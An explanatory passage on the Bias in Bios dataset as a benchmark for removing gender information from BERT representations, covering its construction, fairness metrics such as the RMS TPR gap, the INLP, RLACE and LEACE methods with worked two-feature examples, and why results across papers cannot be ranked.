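# Bias in Bios as a benchmark for linear concept erasure

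## What is Bias in Bios, and how is concept erasure scored on it?

Bias in Bios is a dataset of 397,340 short English biographies from the web, each labeled with the person's profession and gender, recorded as male or female. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, built it to study gender bias in software that predicts people's occupations from text, a task that matters in online recruiting. Since 2020 it has also been a standard test for linear concept erasure. Concept erasure edits a language model's numerical representations of texts so that a classifier can no longer predict a chosen concept from them, in this case gender, while preserving other information. Three well-known erasure methods, INLP (2020), RLACE (2022) and LEACE (2023), were all tested on the dataset. It is still used to test newer methods. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in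 Concept Erasure* (2026) counts it among the field's common benchmarks, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses it on representations from GPT-2, DeepSeek and LLaMA models.

### Representations, linear classifiers and probes

A language model turns a text into lists of numbers, called vectors or representations, and does all its further computing on them. Most of the erasure work on Bias in Bios uses BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT puts a special marker in front of every text, and the vector that its last layer computes for this marker, usually 768 numbers long, represents the whole biography. The numbers have no labels, so researchers usually train a classifier on them to find out whether they encode the subject's gender or occupation.

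A linear classifier is the simplest kind. It multiplies each number in the vector $x$ by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$\text{score}(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

For gender, a positive score might mean "female" and a negative one "male". If the vector is (3, 2), the weights are (2, −1) and the constant is −1, the score is (2 × 3) − (1 × 2) − 1 = 3, so the prediction is "female". Training finds the weights that best fit a set of labelled examples. To predict profession, the classifier uses a separate set of weights for each of the dataset's 28 professions and picks the profession with the highest score. A linear classifier can separate vectors only with flat boundaries, while a nonlinear one, such as a small neural network, can use curved boundaries and so detect patterns that a linear one misses.

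A probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's representations only to learn what they contain. If a linear probe predicts gender well on biographies it has not seen, the representations encode gender in a linearly accessible form. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out two limits to this inference in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research. Low accuracy may mean that the information is absent, or only that the probe is too simple to find it. High accuracy does not show that the model uses the information, since a representation can contain information that no later computation uses.

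### The dataset

The biographies come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. De-Arteaga and colleagues searched sixteen crawls from 2014 to 2018 for lines that begin with what looks like a name, followed by "is a" and a job title from the US government's list of occupations. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, merged a few variants (an economics professor counts as a professor), and removed duplicates by comparing names and occupations. The median biography is 72 tokens (roughly 72 words) long.

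The profession label comes from the biography's opening sentence, which the classifier never sees. If a biography begins by introducing Nancy Lee as a registered nurse, the classifier must predict "nurse" from details in the rest of the text, such as her degree and her experience in patient support.

The professions range in size from 1,406 biographies for rappers to 118,400 for professors. Most also lean heavily towards one gender; over 90% of the nurses, for example, are women (Orgad and Belinkov, 2022, *Choose Your Lenses*). De-Arteaga and colleagues split each profession's biographies into 65% for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing, to keep enough men and women from every profession in each part.

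Later copies differ slightly. When Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the dataset for the INLP experiments in *Null It Out*, some of the pages had disappeared from the web, so they worked with 393,423 biographies. LabHC's *Bias in Bios* copy on Hugging Face is described as that reduced version, but its three parts add up to 396,189. Differences of under 1% are unlikely to change a headline score much, but two papers that both name Bias in Bios may not have used the same texts.

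The gender label deserves more caution than the profession label. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred it from the pronouns in each biography. They regarded it as probably self-identified, because people usually write these third-person biographies themselves or have someone who knows them do it, but they could not be sure who had written any given text. They also acknowledged that a binary label erases people who do not fit it. Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) call the binary scheme unrealistic and reductive in a companion paper, *What's in a Name?*. Erasure results on this dataset therefore apply to the distinction between "he" and "she" biographies.

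### Deleting names and pronouns was not enough

The obvious way to stop a classifier from using gender is to remove gendered words from the text, which De-Arteaga and colleagues tried in 2019. They deleted each subject's first name and eleven words: *he*, *she*, *her*, *his*, *him*, *hers*, *himself*, *herself*, *mr*, *mrs* and *ms*. They trained profession classifiers on both the original and the edited texts, using three representations: a record of which words occur (a "bag of words"), an average of pretrained word vectors, and a recurrent neural network, which reads the words in sequence.

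Those words influenced the predictions. Removing first names from the test biographies and swapping the other gendered words for their opposites changed the predicted profession for 4.6% to 12.2% of people, depending on the representation. Deleting the words barely reduced accuracy, and it narrowed but did not eliminate the differences between men and women.

To check whether gender was still detectable, the team trained classifiers to predict it from the cut biographies. They balanced the sample so that a classifier couldn't do well just by recognising professions, such as by answering "female" for every nurse. They kept only the 21 professions with at least 1,000 training biographies of each gender and drew exactly 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each. Guessing on this sample gives 50% accuracy, even for someone who knows the profession. The bag-of-words classifier still reached 65.5%, and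 the neural network 68.2%. The words the network relied on most included *women*, *husband* and *mother*.

Extending the list to every word correlated with gender would not have been feasible, because a plot of the whole vocabulary showed too many of them. Some of the remaining signal may also come from real differences in specialisation between men and women in the same occupation, which no list of gendered words would cover.

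This made it attractive to erase gender from the representation instead. The text stays intact, including its pronouns. Nobody has to guess which words reveal gender, because an algorithm finds and removes whatever in the vectors predicts the gender labels.

### What erasure is supposed to achieve

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) state the general problem in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, the RLACE paper. Given vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and a concept label for each, the goal is to find a function $r$ such that the edited vectors $r(x_1), \dots, r(x_N)$ do not predict the concept but keep as much other information as possible. Meeting both requirements is difficult, though either is trivial alone. Replacing every vector with zeros removes all gender information but also everything a profession classifier needs, and leaving the vectors unchanged keeps gender along with everything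 else.

For linear erasure, the first demand is that the representations be linearly guarded for gender, meaning that no linear classifier can predict gender from them better than a constant guess would. A nonlinear classifier may still be able to. Linear guarding is still useful because the last step of a typical neural classifier is linear, so erasing gender just before that step limits the information the step can use.

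### Four measures

Papers on Bias in Bios mostly report four numbers: gender recoverability, the TPR gap, the gap correlation, and profession accuracy. Orgad and Belinkov distinguish intrinsic measures, which describe a model's internal representations, from extrinsic measures, which describe how well a system performs a task for different groups of people. Gender recoverability is intrinsic. The TPR gap and the gap correlation are extrinsic. They describe a particular profession classifier trained on the representation, so another classifier trained on the same vectors could score differently. Profession accuracy also describes the classifier, though researchers use it as an indirect sign of how much useful information remains after erasure.

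**Gender recoverability** is the accuracy of a probe that someone trains after the erasure and then tests on $N$ held-out biographies:

$$\text{recoverability} = \frac{\text{number of biographies whose gender the probe predicts correctly}}{N}$$

The probe must be newly trained, because an erasure can easily defeat the classifier it was fitted against while a new classifier can still predict gender from other information in the vector. The score also needs a baseline. In the data that Ravfogel and colleagues used for RLACE, men are a slight majority, so always answering "male" is right 53.52% of the time. A successful linear erasure should bring a linear probe's accuracy down to about that figure. The 2019 deletion experiment used a balanced sample with a baseline of 50%, so its scores of 65.5% and 68.2% are not directly comparable with later recoverability scores.

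**Profession accuracy** is the share of test biographies to which the classifier assigns the right one of the 28 professions:

$$\text{accuracy} = P(\hat{Y} = Y)$$

where $Y$ is the true profession and $\hat{Y}$ the predicted one. Always answering "professor" gives 30%.

**The TPR gap** compares how often the classifier recognises women and men who really do belong to a profession. The true positive rate (TPR) for gender $g$ in profession $y$ is the share of those people whom the classifier places correctly, and the gap is the difference:

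$$\text{TPR}_{g,y} = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid G = g,\; Y = y)$$

$$\text{Gap}_{\text{female},y} = \text{TPR}_{\text{female},y} - \text{TPR}_{\text{male},y}$$

De-Arteaga and colleagues give surgeons as an example. With names and pronouns left in, their bag-of-words classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones, a gap of −0.165 for women. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. Out of 1,000 surgeons, then, 146 are women and 854 are men. The classifier finds about 80 of the women and 606 of the men, so women are 80 of the 686 it identifies, or 11.6%. The general formula, with $\pi$ for the share of women in the profession, is

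$$\text{share of women among those found} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}_{\text{female}}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}_{\text{female}} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{TPR}_{\text{male}}}$$

Whenever the rarer gender also has the lower TPR, its share of the true positives is smaller than $\pi$. A recruiter who relied on such a classifier would see a pool of surgeons even more male than the profession. De-Arteaga and colleagues showed in simulation that the imbalance grows again if the people the classifier finds become the next round's candidates.

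Twenty-eight gaps are awkward to compare between methods, so Romanov and colleagues condensed them into a single score, the root mean square (RMS) of the gaps over the set of professions $C$:

$$\text{Gap}^{\text{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y \in C} \text{Gap}_{y}^{2}}$$

They preferred the root mean square (RMS) to an average because squaring gives more weight to large gaps, which they were more interested in reducing. Take three invented professions with gaps of 0.165, 0.05 and −0.02. The squares are 0.027225, 0.0025 and 0.0004, their mean is about 0.01004, and the square root is about 0.100. The mean of the absolute gaps is only 0.078. The first profession supplies 90% of the sum of squares, so closing the two smaller gaps completely would lower the RMS only to 0.095, whereas halving the large one would lower it to 0.057. Squaring also discards the sign, so the score does not distinguish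 a classifier that misses women from one that misses men.

The RMS gap weights all professions equally, however many biographies they have. Rappers are 0.35% of the biographies in LabHC's copy and professors are 29.8%, but each profession counts for one twenty-eighth of the mean square. If rappers had a gap of 0.5 and men and women had equal rates in every other profession, the RMS gap would be 0.094. Profession accuracy weights professions by their number of biographies, so misclassifying every rapper in the test set would lower it by at most 0.35 percentage points.

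Weighting professions equally is defensible, since unfairness to a small profession also matters, but it makes the score noisier. A test set of about 99,000 biographies contains roughly 350 rappers. If a tenth of them were women, the female TPR would rest on 35 people, and at a true rate of 70% chance alone would typically shift it by about 8 percentage points. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this kind of noise makes several common summaries of group differences too high on average, especially when some groups are small. They did not examine the RMS TPR gap, but it is affected in the same way, because the expected square of a measured gap is the square of the true gap plus the sampling variance. Even a classifier with no true gaps would therefore score somewhat above zero, and small differences in RMS between two methods deserve little weight unless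 repeated runs and an estimate of the sampling error support them.

**The gap correlation** asks whether the gaps follow the existing gender make-up of the professions. It is the Pearson correlation, across the 28 professions, between the TPR gap for women and the percentage of women:

$$\rho = \text{corr}_{y \in C}\left(\text{Gap}_{\text{female},y},\; \pi_{\text{female},y}\right)$$

A correlation near 1 means that the classifier's success rate favours women more in professions with a higher share of women, and favours men more in professions with a higher share of men, as in the surgeon example. In the 2019 experiments, the correlation was between 0.82 and 0.86 with names and pronouns present, and between 0.71 and 0.74 without them.

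Halving every gap halves the RMS score but leaves the correlation unchanged, because the correlation depends on the pattern of the gaps and not their size. A classifier with tiny gaps can therefore have a correlation of 0.8.

Both measures have the advantage that they depend little on how many men and women the test set contains, because a TPR is calculated separately for each gender within a profession. Orgad and Belinkov tested one classifier on the original test data and on versions with equal numbers of men and women in every profession. The correlation for TPR gaps went from 0.78 to 0.75. The correlation for gaps in precision, the share of people assigned to a profession who actually belong to it, went from 0.71 to −0.80 or below, which reverses the apparent direction of the bias.

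## How do INLP, RLACE and LEACE remove gender from a representation?

All three methods edit vectors with a projection, a matrix that flattens the space along chosen directions. The simplest kind, an orthogonal projection along one direction $w$, subtracts from each vector its component in that direction:

$$x' = x - \frac{w \cdot x}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

Afterwards every vector lies on a flat surface perpendicular to $w$, and the space has lost one dimension. The number of dimensions lost is the rank of the erasure. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the directions to remove.

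### A two-feature example

An invented representation with two features per biography illustrates how the three methods differ. Half the biographies describe women and half describe men. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.5. The first feature averages 0.5 for women and −0.5 for men, and the second averages 0 for both, so the difference between the two mean vectors is (1, 0). With women coded as 1 and men as −1, the covariance between the features and gender is half that difference, (0.5, 0), so gender covaries only with the first feature.

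The second feature still helps to predict gender because it shares some of the first feature's variation, and that shared part is the same on average for women and men. Subtracting half the second feature from the first removes this noise, so the best least-squares predictor of gender is proportional to $x_1 - 0.5x_2$, the direction (1, −0.5).

### INLP: train, project, repeat

INLP stands for iterative nullspace projection. It works in rounds:

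1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender, and call its weights $w$.
2. Project every vector onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors for which $w \cdot x = 0$. The classifier now gives every biography the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and repeat, until no classifier beats the majority guess or a fixed number of rounds is up.

INLP has to repeat the projection because other directions usually still predict gender. In the INLP paper, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, under standard training conditions, each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. For a binary concept, each round therefore removes one more dimension.

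In the example, the first round removes the direction (1, −0.5). A biography at (2, 1) moves to (0.8, 1.6), and all the others land on the same line through the origin. The difference between the class means shrinks from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0.4), and the covariance with gender shrinks from (0.5, 0) to (0.1, 0.2). The share of the variance in gender that a linear predictor can explain falls from a third to about 3.6%. A second round removes the only remaining direction and sends every vector to (0, 0), which erases all other information along with gender.

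For the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues changed the first step of each round to train the gender classifier only on people in one randomly chosen profession. They did this because gender can remain readable among, say, the nurses even when the dataset as a whole is guarded, and the TPR gap compares women and men within a profession. On BERT vectors they ran 300 rounds using support vector machines (SVMs), linear classifiers that maximize the margin between two classes.

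This variant aims to remove gender within each profession rather than over the whole dataset. The difference between the mean vectors for women and men can vary across the 28 professions, so even the best choice of directions might need 28 dimensions. Removing gender within every profession also doesn't guarantee removing it overall. If all nurses had the vector (1, 0) and all surgeons (0, 1), no classifier could tell women from men within either profession, but one could still guess gender well across both by answering "female" for nurses and "male" for surgeons.

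### Why INLP removes so many dimensions

The direction that best predicts gender generally differs from the direction of the mean difference between women and men. In the example, the first is (1, −0.5) and the second is (1, 0). Removing the first leaves part of the mean difference, which the next classifier can use. With hundreds of correlated features, this can take many rounds, and each round removes a whole dimension of the representation but only a little of the difference.

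In the RLACE paper, Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, for linear regression, INLP does not find the smallest set of directions whose removal makes the regression fail. Let $X$ be the matrix of centred representations, one per row, and $y$ the vector of centred labels. Removing the single direction $X^\top y$, the covariance between the two, leaves a regression no better than a constant guess. The first round of INLP instead removes the direction of the regression weights, $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$, which is generally different. INLP eventually makes the regression fail too, but it may remove more directions than it needs to. They also proved that INLP is optimal for another family of objectives, which includes maximising covariance. For classification, they had only experimental evidence that removing one direction was enough.

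SVMs have a related problem, which Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) explain geometrically in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. When the classes are separable, the SVM's direction depends only on points at the edges of the two groups, so after the projection most of one group may still lie apart from most of the other.

The extra rounds can also do harm. After one round in the example, the second feature becomes $0.4x_1 + 0.8x_2$. Women and men had the same average on this feature before, but now differ by 0.4, so a profession classifier that used only this feature would now give them different average scores. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that this kind of mixing can occur even when separate features encode gender and profession and the gender features alone predict gender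 perfectly. The gender classifier may still put weight on profession features if they widen its margin. The paper also shows that each effective round shortens the vectors, so enough rounds can reduce the representation to zero.

### RLACE: a game between a predictor and a projection

RLACE, short for relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure, fixes the number of dimensions $k$ in advance and searches for the best projection of that rank. Ravfogel and colleagues set this up as a minimax game:

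$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}_k}\; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell\left(y_n,\; g^{-1}(\theta^\top P x_n)\right)$$

The $y_n$ are the gender labels, $\theta$ holds the weights of a linear predictor, and $g^{-1}$ converts its score into a prediction. The loss $\ell$ penalizes wrong predictions. The projection $P$ comes from $\mathcal{P}_k$, the set of orthogonal projections that remove $k$ dimensions. Training adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss and $P$ to raise it. INLP instead finds the best predictor in each round and removes its direction, without checking whether removing another direction would have hurt prediction more.

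Searching over projections is difficult because the set $\mathcal{P}_k$ is not convex, meaning that a point on the line segment between two members can fall outside the set. In two dimensions, for example, one projection deletes the first feature and another deletes the second. Their average halves both features, and applying it twice leaves a quarter of each. Applying a projection twice has the same effect as applying it once, so the average is not a projection. A small gradient step away from a projection usually leaves the set too.

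RLACE therefore enlarges the set to its convex hull, which adds all such averages. This hull is called the Fantope:

$$\mathcal{F}_k = \{A \;:\; A = A^\top,\; 0 \preceq A \preceq I,\; \text{tr}(A) = k\}$$

$A$ is easiest to read as the part to be removed, so that $P = I - A$. The conditions require $A$ to be symmetric, with eigenvalues that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to $k$. The edit removes the component along an eigenvector completely if its eigenvalue is 1, halves it if the eigenvalue is 0.5, and leaves it unchanged if the eigenvalue is 0.

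The algorithm then alternates between three steps:

1. Hold the projection fixed and take a gradient step on $\theta$ that lowers the loss.
2. Hold $\theta$ fixed and take a gradient step on the matrix that raises the loss.
3. Replace the matrix with the nearest one in the Fantope. This means subtracting the same constant from every eigenvalue and cutting off the results at 0 and 1, with the constant chosen so that they add up to $k$. For $k = 1$, eigenvalues of 1.3, 0.6 and 0.1 become 0.85, 0.15 and 0.

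At the end, RLACE rounds the result to a true projection by completely removing the $k$ directions with the largest eigenvalues and keeping the rest intact. Partial removal would not stop a predictor from using a feature, since it can make up for a halved feature by doubling its weight. In a test on word vectors with $k = 6$, six eigenvalues were already close to 1 and the others close to 0, so the rounding changed little.

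The relaxation does not guarantee that the alternating steps find the best projection. With the usual logistic loss, the relaxed game is not convex–concave, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe it that way. When the predictor is fixed, the loss is convex in the matrix, but it would need to be concave because the matrix is chosen to maximise it. They found that the objective did not converge smoothly, so they stopped at intervals to freeze the projection and train a fresh predictor to convergence. They then kept the projection that gave the fresh predictor the highest loss.

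With squared loss and $k = 1$, the game has an exact solution, which is the covariance direction from the regression result above. In the two-feature example, this solution deletes the first feature and keeps the second, so (2, 1) becomes (0, 1). The size of the edit, measured as the average squared distance between the original and edited vectors, is the variance of the deleted feature, which is 1.

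### LEACE: equal means are enough

LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, needs no search, because Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when a representation is linearly guarded. They proved that three conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of the concept has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction.
- Every class has the same mean vector.
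- Every component of the representation has zero covariance with the concept label.

The proof is short for a binary label, with $Z = 1$ for women and $Z = 0$ for men. Suppose the two groups have the same mean vector. A linear classifier's average score for a group is the score it gives to the group's mean vector, so both groups have the same average score. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. The classifier therefore does no better than a constant guess that gives everybody the average score.

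For the other direction, suppose that no weights improve on the best constant guess under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. That guess assigns everyone the probability $p$, the share of women. Starting from zero weights, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p - Z)X] = -\text{Cov}(X, Z)$$

If the covariance were not zero, a small step in its direction would lower the loss, which contradicts the assumption. And because

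$$\text{Cov}(X, Z) = p\,(\mathbb{E}[X \mid Z = 1] - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

zero covariance means that the women's mean equals the overall mean, and so also the men's.

Multiplying a representation $x$ by a matrix $P$ also multiplies its covariance with the gender label, $\Sigma_{XZ}$, by $P$. An edit of the form $Px + b$ therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$. For binary gender, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ spans a single direction, so removing one dimension is always enough.

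The theorem does not cover accuracy, because it applies only to convex losses. Suppose 90% of women score 1 on some feature and 10% score −9, while men have the same values with the signs reversed. Both groups average 0, but a cut-off at 0 identifies gender correctly 90% of the time. Training with cross-entropy would not find that cut-off, because the few extreme scores cancel out the rest. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn that equalising means can fail in such cases, and they propose a version based on a multidimensional median, which outliers affect less but which is slow to compute exactly in high dimensions. The fitted edit also equalises the means of the training data, so the means of new biographies will match only approximately.

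*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines a representation as guarded if the best predictor of the chosen type gains less than a small amount $\varepsilon$ of information about the concept.

### The LEACE formula

Many matrices satisfy $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$, including the one that sets everything to zero. Belrose and colleagues looked for the one that changes the vectors least, and found a closed formula:

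$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,P_{W\Sigma_{XZ}}\,W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

It works from right to left:

1. Subtract the mean and multiply by $W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$, where $\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of the features. This is called whitening, and it leaves the features uncorrelated and with equal variance. The $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse where one exists.
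2. Project orthogonally onto the whitened covariance with gender, $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. This isolates the component that predicts gender linearly.
3. Multiply by $W^{+}$ to undo the whitening.
4. Subtract the result from the original vector.

Everything in the formula comes from means and covariances, which a computer can collect in one pass through the data.

For a binary concept, and when $\Sigma_{XX}$ has an inverse, the formula simplifies. Write $a$ for the covariance with gender and $\beta = \Sigma_{XX}^{-1}a$ for the least-squares weights:

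$$r(x) = x - \frac{\beta \cdot (x - \mathbb{E}[X])}{\beta \cdot a}\, a$$

Like least-squares INLP, LEACE uses the regression weights $\beta$ to determine how much to subtract from each vector, but it subtracts along the mean difference $a$. This projection is called oblique because the vectors do not move at right angles to the surface they land on.

In the example, LEACE subtracts $x_1 - 0.5x_2$ from the first feature, which leaves $0.5x_2$. The second feature doesn't change, so (2, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). The mean squared change to the representation is the variance of the subtracted part, $1 + 0.25 - 2(0.5)(0.5) = 0.75$.

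| Edit | $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes | Mean difference left | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, one round | $(0.2x_1 + 0.4x_2,\; 0.4x_1 + 0.8x_2)$ | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.6 |
| INLP, two rounds | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 2 |
| Deleting the first feature | $(0,\; x_2)$ | (0, 0) | 1 |
| LEACE | $(0.5x_2,\; x_2)$ | (0, 0) | 0.75 |

The example also shows why no other edit of this form can change the representation less. Each new feature must be a combination of the old ones that has no covariance with gender, and here only multiples of $x_2$ qualify. The best substitute for the first feature is its least-squares prediction from the second, $0.5x_2$, and the second feature can stay unchanged. Because each feature's best substitute is found separately, giving one feature's errors more weight than another's would not change the answer. Belrose and colleagues proved more generally that LEACE minimises the mean squared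 change under every distance measure that comes from an inner product, including Euclidean distance.

"Smallest" applies only to edits that apply the same rule to every vector, without knowing the person's gender. If the gender label is available for every biography, including those in the test set, Belrose and colleagues show that a smaller edit exists. In the example, it subtracts 0.5 from the first feature for women and adds 0.5 for men, a squared change of only 0.25 per vector.

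### Mean projection and SAL

The equal-means theorem also applies to two methods published the year before LEACE. Mean projection, from Haghighatkhah and colleagues, subtracts each vector's component along the difference between the class means. *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced spectral attribute removal (SAL), which removes the directions that covary most strongly with the concept. SAL finds them with a singular value decomposition of the covariance between representation and label. Removing every direction with nonzero covariance guarantees linear guardedness. For binary gender the two methods are mathematically the same, and in the example both delete the first feature.

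They change the representation more than LEACE does, but this need not affect the predictions of a linear profession classifier retrained after erasure. A classifier trained on $(0, x_2)$ can make exactly the same predictions as one trained on $(0.5x_2, x_2)$, because both representations contain only $x_2$. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that if two projections remove the same directions, refitting a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) gives identical predictions after either, provided the loss has a unique minimum. For binary gender, LEACE, SAL and mean projection all remove the same direction.

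The choice among them matters when the refitting uses regularisation, or when the old classifier stays in place. A frozen classifier that relies on the first feature would receive 0 in its place after mean projection, but half the second feature after LEACE. Even then, the edit that moves the vectors least may not be the one that best preserves profession. Holstege and colleagues therefore propose SPLICE, which removes the same directions as LEACE but also keeps the covariance between the representation and a chosen task label, such as profession, unchanged.

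## What did the three papers report, and which numbers can be compared?

All three papers tested their method on [CLS] vectors from frozen, pretrained BERT and used a linear classifier to predict profession from them. The last column of the table below shows the fall in the RMS TPR gap relative to the unedited vectors in the same paper. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Paper and edit | Gender recoverability (%) | Profession accuracy (%) | RMS TPR gap | Gap correlation | Fall in gap |
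|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP paper: unedited | – | 80.9 | 0.184 | 0.883 | |
| INLP, 300 classifiers | – | 75.2 | 0.095 | 0.470 | 48% |
| RLACE paper: unedited | 99.32 | 79.14 | 0.145 | 0.813 | |
| RLACE, rank 1 | 52.48 | 78.86 | 0.109 | 0.680 | 25% |
| RLACE, rank 100 | 52.77 | 77.28 | 0.102 | 0.615 | 30% |
| INLP, rank 1 | 98.98 | 79.09 | 0.137 | 0.816 | 6% |
| INLP, rank 100 | 53.21 | 71.94 | 0.099 | 0.604 | 32% |
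| *LEACE*: unedited | – | 79.3 | 0.198 | 0.867 | |
| LEACE, without refitting | – | 77.3 | 0.084 | 0.392 | 58% |
| LEACE, with refitting | – | 78.1 | 0.158 | – | 20% |

### INLP in 2020

INLP roughly halved both the gap and the gap correlation, but lowered profession accuracy by 5.7 points. Ravfogel and colleagues also tried it on two simpler representations. On the sum of a biography's FastText word vectors, INLP with 150 classifiers lowered the gap from 0.184 to 0.089 and accuracy from 78.1% to 73.0%. On a bag of words, INLP with 100 classifiers lowered the gap from 0.203 to 0.124, while accuracy rose from 78.2% to 80.1%. A projection cannot add information, so accuracy probably rose because the profession classifier overfitted less.

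The gap correlation fell from 0.896 to 0.425 for FastText and from 0.894 to 0.670 for the bag of words. The paper reports the second change as a decrease of 33.4%, but it is 25% of the starting value. Deleting names and pronouns in the 2019 experiments had left correlations above 0.7, so INLP reached lower correlations without removing those words.

With a bag of words, each feature is a word, so we can see what the projection altered. The profession classifier's weights changed most for *ms.*, *mr.*, *his* and *her*, followed by *he*, *she* and *mrs.* The next largest changes were for *specializes*, *english* and *practices*, which have no obvious link to gender. Ravfogel and colleagues suspected that some of these words reflected chance correlations in the data.

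Neither the main text nor the appendices report how well gender could be recovered from the biographies. The 2020 results therefore show how the profession classifier changed, but not whether a linear classifier could still predict gender after the 300 projections.

### RLACE against INLP in 2022

The RLACE paper reported the missing gender-probe accuracy and compared RLACE with INLP on the same vectors. Before erasure, a linear probe identified gender 99.32% of the time. Removing one direction with RLACE reduced this to 52.48%, while removing one with INLP left it at 98.98%. INLP reached 53.21% after removing 100 directions, but this lowered profession accuracy by 7.2 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing one direction with RLACE.

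After both successful erasures, probes scored slightly below the 53.52% that always predicting "male" would achieve. A score further below that baseline doesn't indicate more thorough erasure. It only means that the probe predicts "female" for some people, and that those predictions aren't based on any useful information about them.

At rank 100, RLACE reduced profession accuracy by only 1.9 points, probably because removing one direction was already enough to reduce the gender predictor to a constant guess. Removing 99 more could hardly raise the predictor's loss, so RLACE's objective did little to favor directions that mattered for anything else. INLP, in contrast, selected directions that helped a classifier predict gender, and in this dataset such directions often help predict profession too.

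INLP and RLACE differ by nearly 7 points in accuracy, but much less clearly in fairness. Rank-100 INLP left a gap of 0.099 and rank-1 RLACE left one of 0.109, and Ravfogel and colleagues described the reductions as similar. They ran each experiment five times but reported no standard deviations for frozen BERT, so a difference of 0.01 is weak evidence that INLP made the classifier fairer.

### LEACE in 2023

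Belrose and colleagues plotted gender recoverability against the size of the edit for all three methods, with INLP and RLACE at ranks from 1 to 100 and LEACE at rank 1. Only LEACE reached chance accuracy with a small edit. RLACE came close, but INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster.

LEACE makes smaller edits than INLP and RLACE, as expected, because its formula minimises the size of the edit. The figure shows that this advantage holds on real BERT vectors, but it includes no results on profession. Neither the text nor the appendices give profession accuracy or TPR gaps for INLP and RLACE, so LEACE's fairness scores can't be compared with theirs from the same experiment.

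The description of the profession classifier also makes those scores hard to interpret. Belrose and colleagues report an accuracy of 77.3% and a gap of 0.084 for a classifier fitted on the projected representations. They then report 78.1% and 0.158 after *re-fitting* the classifier on the projected representations. Taken literally, these descriptions refer to the same procedure, yet the results differ.

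Most likely, the first classifier was trained on the original vectors and then applied to the edited ones, and the second was trained on the edited vectors. The accuracies fit this interpretation, since a classifier that can adapt to the edit should lose less accuracy than one that cannot. The table is based on this interpretation.

On this reading, refitting recovered 0.8 points of accuracy and undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. The old classifier's weights were fixed before the edit, but the refitted classifier could give more weight to any remaining features that helped predict profession. Some of those features may still differ between, say, female and male surgeons, because LEACE does not equalise the averages within each profession.

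### Why the numbers do not form a ranking

The final gaps in the table are not directly comparable across papers, because the baselines for nominally the same model range from 0.145 to 0.198. That difference is larger than the improvement the RLACE paper found for rank-1 RLACE. Sorting by final gap would put LEACE without refitting first, at 0.084, and the 2020 version of INLP second, at 0.095. It would also put the RLACE paper's *unedited* vectors, at 0.145, ahead of refitted LEACE, at 0.158.

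The data do not explain the difference between the first two baselines. The INLP and RLACE papers used the same split, with 255,710 biographies for training, 39,369 for development and 98,344 for testing. Several other things did change:

- **Size of the vectors.** For RLACE, Ravfogel and colleagues first reduced the vectors to 300 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. The 2020 experiments used BERT's vectors at full length. It is unclear whether the unedited baseline in the RLACE paper also used the shorter vectors. If it did not, part of the measured loss in accuracy comes from PCA.
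- **INLP's settings.** In 2020 INLP removed up to 300 of 768 dimensions, and each of its classifiers saw only people from one profession. In 2022 it removed 100 of 300, and the paper does not mention the one-profession rule, which could affect the TPR gap directly.
- **Data used to find the directions.** RLACE saw only the first 100,000 training biographies, to save time.
- **Refitting.** Both earlier papers retrained the profession classifier after the projection. The best-known LEACE figures, 77.3% and 0.084, appear to come from a classifier that nobody retrained.

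Dividing each gap by its own baseline removes the most obvious problem, but not the others. Even after this adjustment, INLP's relative reduction was 48% in one paper and 32% in the next. That difference of 16 percentage points between two tests of the same method is more than twice the 7 points between INLP and RLACE in the 2022 paper.

Refitting matters even more. LEACE's reduction falls from 58% to 20% when it is obtained in the same way as INLP's 48%. Only rank-1 INLP, which removed almost no gender information, has a smaller reduction in the table. LEACE's 0.084 against INLP's 0.095 therefore doesn't show that LEACE is fairer than INLP. The 20% figure doesn't show that LEACE is the least fair of the three methods either, because the baselines and settings still differ.

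Only numbers from the same paper can be soundly compared. This allows comparisons of INLP with RLACE in the 2022 paper, of the three methods' erasure curves in the LEACE figure, and of LEACE with and without refitting.

### When refitting makes different methods equivalent

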